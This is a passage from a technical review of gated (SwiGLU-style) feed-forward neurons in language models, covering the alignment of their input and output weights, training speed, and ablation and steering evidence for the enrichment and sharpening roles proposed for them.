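Only the models with both showed clear alignment. The comparison between the first two rows is the most reliable, because these models reached almost the same loss. The other two kinds trained worse, so disrupted training could explain their lack of alignment. Two models with 125 million parameters showed the same contrast; the median cosine was 0.134 with the leak and −0.081 without it. More leak didn't mean more alignment, since doubling the negative values gave a median of about 0.117, lower than with the normal SiLU.

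The average gate value could explain part of this. If training favours layers that contract their input, a neuron whose gate value is positive on average has to write against its linear input, and one with a negative average has to write along it. This would fit OLMo-1B if its gates were more open early in training and closed later. It would also fit the slightly negative cosines in models without the leak, whose gate values can't be negative. But the average gate value can't be the whole explanation, because the models in the third row developed no alignment even though they kept their negative gate values in the output and 88% to 89% of their gates were closed. It also isn't established that training favours contraction.

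Alignment also seems easier to keep than to form. The two conversions of Llama-2-7B to ReLU gates were trained further without the leak, one for about 5 billion tokens and the other for 34.6 billion. Their median cosines were still 0.299 and 0.269, compared with 0.321 in the original model. The further training may have been too short to undo the alignment produced by a full pretraining run.

### Why gated layers train faster

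*The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* proposes an explanation based on training speed for the advantage of gated layers. Adjusting a model's weights to reduce the error on one example also changes its output on other examples. The size of the change on another example depends on the dot product of the two examples' gradients, which here means the slopes of the model's output with respect to all its weights. The neural tangent kernel is the matrix of these dot products for all pairs of examples.

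The condition number κ is the kernel's largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. The number of training steps needed to reach a given error is, in the worst case, roughly proportional to κ. For two-layer networks with random starting weights, the researchers derived that adding the linear input changes the cosine between the gradients of two examples to approximately

cosine with gate = cosine without gate × cosine between the two inputs

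Since the last factor is at most 1 in size, different examples interfere less with each other. For example, suppose two inputs have a cosine of 0.5 and, without the gate, their gradients have a cosine of 0.6. If we scale the gradients to length 1, the kernel has eigenvalues of 1.6 and 0.4, so κ is 4. With the gate, the gradients' cosine falls to 0.3, the eigenvalues become 1.3 and 0.7, and κ falls to about 1.9.

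The error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.5, the two factors in this example are 0.2 and 0.8 without the gate, and 0.35 and 0.65 with it. If the error starts out three times as large along the first eigenvector as along the second, the ungated network has the lower total squared error after one step, at 1.00 compared with 1.53. After five steps, the gated network has the lower error, at 0.014 compared with 0.107. The researchers observed training curves crossing in this way for small networks on random data and on handwritten digits.

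They also found lower condition numbers when they put gated layers into GPT-2 and an image transformer. But at the same training loss, gated and ungated models had about the same gap between training loss and loss on new data, so gating seems to speed up learning rather than improve generalisation. The benefit comes from multiplying by the linear input, whatever the activation function, which fits Shazeer's result for the variant with no activation function.

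This account doesn't explain conditional neurons. The networks in the theory output a single number, so a neuron's output weight is also a single number and has no direction to compare with the linear input. The theory also assumes that the layers are so wide that each weight hardly moves from its random starting value, but alignment requires weights to turn a long way. Gated layers could therefore train faster for the reason the theory gives even if no neuron became a conditional enrichment neuron.

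### Questions without an experiment

None of these studies tested whether the early German detectors have any role in forming the later circuit. One could disable all 229 neurons at checkpoint 10, continue training, and see whether neuron 669 or another neuron takes on the same function. Retraining the model with a different warm-up would show whether the sudden joint appearance depends on the learning rate.

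Researchers also have not tested whether the leak is necessary for alignment in large models, or how the alignment helps prediction. The causal evidence comes from models with at most 125 million parameters, whose weights align only weakly.

The most basic unknown about gated neurons is the order in which their parts develop. The linear input and output might align first and the gate acquire its condition later, as in Pythia, where the trigrams came before their dependence on German. Or the gate might respond to something specific from early on. Dam and Gopalakrishnan followed medians and signs through training, and Gerstner and Schütze counted their six classes in finished models, so neither study shows how individual neurons change class. Measuring the angles at each OLMo-1B checkpoint would show when a neuron changed class. Running the same texts through each checkpoint would show when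 its gate began to respond to its eventual condition.

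## What conditional neurons do to the model's predictions

The angles between a neuron's weights describe what it does to a direction in the residual stream, but not whether this affects the model's next-token prediction. Gerstner and Schütze nevertheless proposed roles for two kinds of neuron, based mainly on where they occur in the model. They suggested that conditional enrichment neurons in the early-middle layers add related facts about the subject of the text, and that depletion neurons in the last layers remove information that isn't needed to predict the next token. They ran no ablations in their 2025 paper, but named them as the next step.

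### The enrichment and sharpening hypothesis

The idea of enrichment comes from research on factual recall. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how models complete sentences such as "Ireland's capital is the city of". They describe three steps:

1. At the last token of the subject ("Ireland"), the early feed-forward layers add many related concepts to the stream. The model hasn't yet read what the sentence will ask about Ireland, so it can't add only the right one. This step is the enrichment.
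2. Attention carries information about the relation ("capital") to the last position.
3. In later layers, attention at the last position picks out the attribute that fits the relation ("Dublin").

The second idea is that a model works in stages. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones and compared the damage at different depths. They proposed four stages. The first layers combine word fragments into words and phrases, the next build features of the text ("feature engineering"), later layers turn these features into candidate predictions, and the last layers remove whatever doesn't help predict the next token ("residual sharpening").

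Gerstner and Schütze match conditional enrichment neurons with the feature engineering stage and depletion neurons with the residual sharpening stage. The depths fit, since conditional enrichment dominates the early-middle layers of all 12 models and the median input-output cosine turns negative at the end. But many things change with depth, so a match in depth is weak evidence that these neurons carry out those stages.

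A neuron can add new information even when its output weight is similar to its linear input weight. If the two have a cosine of 0.8, the part of the output weight perpendicular to the input weight is √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 times as long as the whole output weight. At a cosine of 0.5, it is 0.87 times as long. Few neurons have a cosine above 0.8, so nearly all write a substantial amount that they didn't read through the linear input. Gerstner and Schütze take this as a sign that the neurons add "novel but related information". But the late-layer enrichment neurons they looked at wrote the same concept that they read, so those neurons seem to reinforce predictions instead of adding facts.

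The same geometry also leads to an objection, because the hypothesis depends on related concepts having clearly overlapping directions. If the directions for "Ireland" and "Dublin" were unrelated, a neuron that reads one and writes the other would count as an orthogonal output neuron. Such facts would then come from that class, which is the largest in OLMo-7B and which Gerstner and Schütze don't connect with recall.

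A further problem is that Geva and colleagues studied GPT-2 and GPT-J, which have no gates. In the GPT-2 models whose weights researchers have compared, the most frequently active early neurons have output weights that point against their input weights. A layer can therefore enrich the representation of a subject without many neurons whose input and output weights are aligned. The word "enrichment" is used both for a change in the information at a token and for the angle between a neuron's input and output weights.

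Closed gates also limit what conditional enrichment neurons can do. Dam and Gopalakrishnan point out that neurons with aligned weights and mostly closed gates must on average contract what they read. In their measurements, strengthening neurons with open gates amplified the previous layer's output by only 1% to 7%. This doesn't refute the hypothesis that conditional enrichment neurons add facts, because added facts would mostly lie outside the direction a neuron reads, and an average over all tokens is weak evidence about the last token of a subject. If these neurons do supply facts about Ireland, their gates should be open on "Ireland" much more often than on an average token.

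There is less evidence for the late half of the hypothesis. In a footnote to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage and colleagues had already suggested that neurons with opposed input and output weights could delete information under certain conditions. Gurnee and colleagues observed that suppression neurons, which lower the scores of a set of tokens, seem to activate when a token from the set is plausible but uncertain. This could sharpen the model's prediction, or it could keep the model from committing too early. Gerstner and Schütze found depletion neurons harder to interpret than enrichment neurons. All the depletion neurons they examined removed what they read in some contexts, but the "again" neuron reinforced it in others.

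### The influence of weakening neurons

Gerstner, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2026) followed up on this question in *Weakening neurons*, and in its full title they credit these neurons with an "outsize influence". Dam and Gopalakrishnan cite the paper's finding that weakening neurons have a strong effect when their gate values are negative, and they adopted the terms "strengthening" and "weakening" from it.

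This supports the view that weakening neurons matter, but it doesn't fit easily with the idea that they matter because they remove things. A negative gate value reverses a neuron's behaviour, so weakening neurons aren't weakening anything when the effect appears at negative gate values. For example, the "again" neuron seems to support "again" when its gate is slightly closed.

The effect is surprising for two reasons. With SiLU, a closed gate multiplies the linear input by at most 0.278 in absolute value, while an open gate has no such limit. And in OLMo-7B, neurons that write against their linear input tend to have open gates more often than other neurons do, so a negative gate value is the less common state for them.

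If weakening neurons strongly affect predictions through negative gate values, they more likely do so by writing particular directions at particular tokens than by rescaling the whole stream. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that weakening neurons with closed gates changed the damping of the previous layer's output by at most 0.013 in any of their ten gated models, while strengthening neurons with closed gates supplied most or all of the damping. A small effect on damping doesn't rule out a large effect on predictions, because a neuron can change a token's score a lot while contributing nothing to an average over directions.

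To support residual sharpening, an experiment would have to show that removing these neurons while their gates are open harms the model's predictions, and that the harm comes from irrelevant information left in the residual stream. The hypothesis covers only the last layers, so an effect in earlier layers would need another explanation.

### How much the gate value alone reveals

The gate sets the condition, but its value alone doesn't identify the neurons that matter at a token, because the size of a neuron's contribution also depends on the linear input reading and the length of the output weight. A neuron with a gate reading of 0.2 and a linear input reading of 10 has an activation of 1.10. A neuron with a gate reading of 2 and a linear input reading of 0.1 has an activation of only 0.18, so ranking the two by their gates would put them in the wrong order.

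In practice, the gate is still a good guide to which activations a model can do without. Dam and Gopalakrishnan set the smaller half of all gate values to zero in ten models, using CATS, a method that Lee and colleagues (2024) developed to let a model skip part of the computation. This worsened the models' predictions by at most 0.35 nats. Removing only 3.7% to 13.1% of the open-gate activations, chosen at random, worsened them by the same amount.

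Gates are open only 17% to 38% of the time in these models, so this is at most about 5% of all activations. Removing a random activation from an open gate therefore does, on average, at least ten times as much damage as removing one of the activations with small gate values. This assumes that damage grows roughly in proportion to the number of activations removed, which is unlikely to hold exactly.

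This test doesn't justify ignoring every closed gate. Depending on the model, 59% to 85% of the values that the method removed came from closed gates, so many closed gates kept their values. Those were the ones with the largest negative values, around the low point of the SiLU curve.

In the grammar experiments by Kong and colleagues, silencing the negative values of closed gates in 2% of the neurons doubled the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B, an increase in loss of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. That is roughly twice the largest increase Dam and Gopalakrishnan found when they removed the smaller half of all gate values in their models. The two experiments used different texts, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. But a method that ranks single activations by the gate could overlook these neurons, because their importance lies in the differences between small values.

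The size of the gate value is thus useful for deciding which activations to skip when a small loss in quality is acceptable. It is less useful for explaining a model, because a neuron can have a small gate value at the token where its effect is most specific.

### Correlation, ablation and steering

Three kinds of study can provide evidence about a neuron's role. A correlational study records when the neuron is active. An ablation study removes the neuron's contribution and measures what the model does worse without it. A steering study sets the neuron's activation to a chosen value and observes what the model does. These studies can produce different results for the same neuron.

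Language neurons are a good example. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) compares two ways of ranking neurons for English and Chinese. One uses the size of the activation. The other multiplies the activation by the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to that activation. If a is the activation and L the loss, removing the neuron changes the loss by approximately

−a × ∂L/∂a

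Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on Chinese text and a gradient of zero. It ranks at the top by activation, but a small change to it has almost no effect on the loss. A neuron with an activation of 3 and a gradient of −0.02 ranks lower, yet removing it should raise the loss by about 0.06. The formula only estimates the effect of an ablation and can't replace one, because it assumes the loss changes linearly between the current activation and zero.

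The study covered 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. For each language, it ablated the neurons with the highest products of gradient and activation and measured the loss on 44 new sentences per language. In all 17 models, ablation increased the loss more for the targeted language when the English and Chinese results were combined. The results for a single language were less consistent, and in some models the confidence interval included zero. The method of ranking neurons also affected which language stood out and how clearly. The paper concludes only that most models have some language-specific structure that can be located.

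Steering can have much larger effects. In *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026), setting a single neuron's activation to a calibrated level switched the model's output from English to Chinese on all 12 test prompts, starting with the next token. Another neuron changed the arithmetic operation, so that the model answered "3 + 4" with 12. This is the correct product, which suggests that the neuron selects the operation and other parts of the model do the calculation.

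These effects occur only within a certain range of activation values. When the researchers pushed the language neuron to the top of its range, the output was still in Chinese but no longer coherent. Measuring only the language of the output would not have revealed this loss of coherence.

This result can be right even though the circuit analysis by Arora and colleagues found no single neuron that controlled the output language when a model produced antonyms. Steering shows that a neuron can switch the language when researchers set it to a chosen value, which the model may never reach by itself. Arora and colleagues looked for neurons the model was using on the prompts they studied. One neuron might be enough to change the language even if the model normally relies on many.

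Ablation addresses the second question more directly, but its result depends on what replaces the activation. The "again" neuron has an open gate and a negative linear input reading on about two thirds of tokens, so it subtracts its output weight on those tokens. Setting its activation to zero removes this constant effect along with any information the neuron carries. Replacing the activation with its average keeps the constant effect. If the average comes from a different kind of text, as when Quirke and colleagues gave the German neuron its typical value on English text, the experiment measures how much a wrong signal about the context worsens the model's predictions.

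The measured effect of removing a conditional neuron depends as much on the text as on the replacement value. The context neurons in Pythia hardly affected the loss outside their own contexts. A neuron whose gate tests for a rare condition could be essential when that condition holds and still appear useless on average. If removing it raises the loss by 0.5 nats on one token in 10,000 and changes nothing elsewhere, the average increase is 0.00005 nats, which is too small to detect on an ordinary benchmark.

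### Why removing a neuron may seem to do nothing

Removing a neuron may have little effect because the neuron is unimportant or because other neurons carry the same information. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) gives a clear example of such redundancy in an experimental architecture whose hidden units combine two inputs by logical operations. One unit distinguished function words, such as "the" and "of", from content words, but removing it changed the loss by less than 0.001 nats.

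The researchers then removed the direction that represents this distinction from the first layer's output, which affected every unit that contributed to that direction. Removing it did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of the same size, and the damage was 1.6 times as great at function words. For a unit that marked sentence boundaries, the corresponding figures were 228 and 4.2. The model relied on both distinctions, but not on either unit alone.

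This second kind of test, which removes a direction, shows that the model needs the information but doesn't show that it needs any of the neurons that write it. The evidence also comes from an unusual architecture, so the same redundancy may be weaker or stronger in a SwiGLU model.

Ablating a neuron can also change what other neurons write, which McGrath and colleagues called the Hydra effect. Conditional neurons can produce this effect in a simple way. Suppose one neuron raises the score of "again" by 1, and a later weakening neuron removes 30% of whatever leaning towards "again" it reads. The final increase is 0.7. If researchers remove the first neuron, the second has nothing to subtract, so the score falls by 0.7 instead of 1. In a record of each neuron's contribution, the later neuron would go from −0.3 to 0, which might look as if it were compensating for the missing neuron.

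The later neuron's output is a fixed share of its input, so it changes in proportion to the size of the ablation. This response doesn't require a mechanism that detects damage and activates a backup.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan's decomposition of cancellation between layers makes it possible to estimate the size of this effect for whole layers. In units of the previous layer's output v, the stream along v after the next layer is

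1 + A + C − D

where A is the contribution of attention, C the co-writing and D the damping. If we remove v from the stream before the feed-forward part reads it and assume that attention stays the same, the result is

A + C

The difference between the two is 1 − D. In Llama-3.2-1B, D is 0.497, so the next layer makes up for about half of the missing output along that direction. It makes up for about a third in Qwen2.5-0.5B and OLMo-1B, 12% in OLMoE, and none in gpt-oss-20b.

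The same ablation may therefore appear to do less damage in one model than in another because the next layer compensates more. Comparing the effects of conditional neurons in Llama and OLMoE, for example, would require measuring this compensation too. Compensation is much harder to predict for a single neuron, because individual directions vary widely around the average. In every gated model, changes along the most strongly damped 5% of directions shrank by at least 77%, while changes along at least another 5% grew by a third or more.

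Quirke and colleagues measured the German neuron's direct effect by ablating it while holding later layers at their normal activations, which excludes those layers' response to its removal. A neuron's direct effect can be large even when ordinary ablation, which lets later layers respond, does little harm. For many purposes, ordinary ablation is still the more relevant measure because it shows how the model performs without the neuron.

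Compensation isn't always enough. When Kong and colleagues silenced the negative readings of their unusual neurons in different layers, small amounts of damage added up across the layers. They also repeated the intervention during training, and it did more harm as these neurons emerged and stabilised. Later layers evidently can't restore information that was available only in those neurons.

### A few units can dominate the result for a whole class

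Ablating an entire class of neurons avoids some of the problems with ablating single neurons, since the members can no longer compensate for one another. But a very small part of the class may cause the total effect. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that masking three units in a model with 72 billion parameters made it collapse completely. Across the models in the study, perplexity rose by up to 20 orders of magnitude. The collapse was sudden, and the researchers found the same units regardless of which text they used.

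The paper calls these units neurons and counts more than 1.1 billion of them in the 72-billion-parameter model. They can't be hidden units with three weight vectors each. Even if each vector had only 1,000 entries, a hidden unit would need 3,000 parameters, so the model could have at most 24 million. We therefore can't use the result to say how many conditional neurons a model needs.

It is still a reason for caution about class ablations, because many of the critical units were in the matrices that hold the output weights. *Leverage Is Not Reach* describes a similar case in which ablating one very large weight turned every answer into repetitive text. The weight dominated the length of the stream at the first position of the text but contributed little where the model was generating its answer. If a class of neurons includes a unit like this, removing the class will break the model, and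 researchers may wrongly attribute the damage to the angle between the weights.

The classes also differ in size, which makes it hard to compare the damage from removing them. In OLMo-7B, conditional enrichment neurons make up more than a third of all neurons, while depletion neurons make up well under 1%, so it would not be surprising if removing the enrichment neurons caused severe damage. Dividing the damage by the number of neurons removed isn't enough to correct for this, because damage may grow much faster than that number.

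### How to test the hypothesis

Researchers could test the early half using facts that the model already completes correctly. They would first count how many words related to the subject the stream contains at the subject's last token, the measure that Geva and colleagues relied on. They would then replace the activations of conditional enrichment neurons in the early-middle layers with their averages, at that token only, and count again.

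The best control would be a set of other neurons from the same layers whose outputs at that token have the same combined length as those of the conditional enrichment neurons. Matching only the number of neurons would not be enough, because conditional enrichment neurons may write larger or smaller vectors than the others. Repeating the test without the few most influential neurons would show whether the effect comes from the class as a whole or only from those few.

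Activations from open and closed gates need to be ablated separately because conditional enrichment neurons with closed gates help to contract the stream. Removing the whole class therefore changes the general scale of the layer's output as well as any facts the neurons supply. If the hypothesis is right, the related words should disappear when researchers remove the open-gate activations and mostly remain when they remove the closed-gate ones. If orthogonal output neurons supply as many related words, the alignment of the weights has little to do with factual recall.

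In the late half, removing depletion neurons' open-gate activations could have one of two effects. If these neurons sharpen the model's prediction, removing the activations should leave more irrelevant information in the stream and spread probability over words that don't fit. If they mainly suppress plausible but uncertain words, as Gurnee and colleagues' observation suggests, the model should become more confident in its leading candidates, including when they are wrong.
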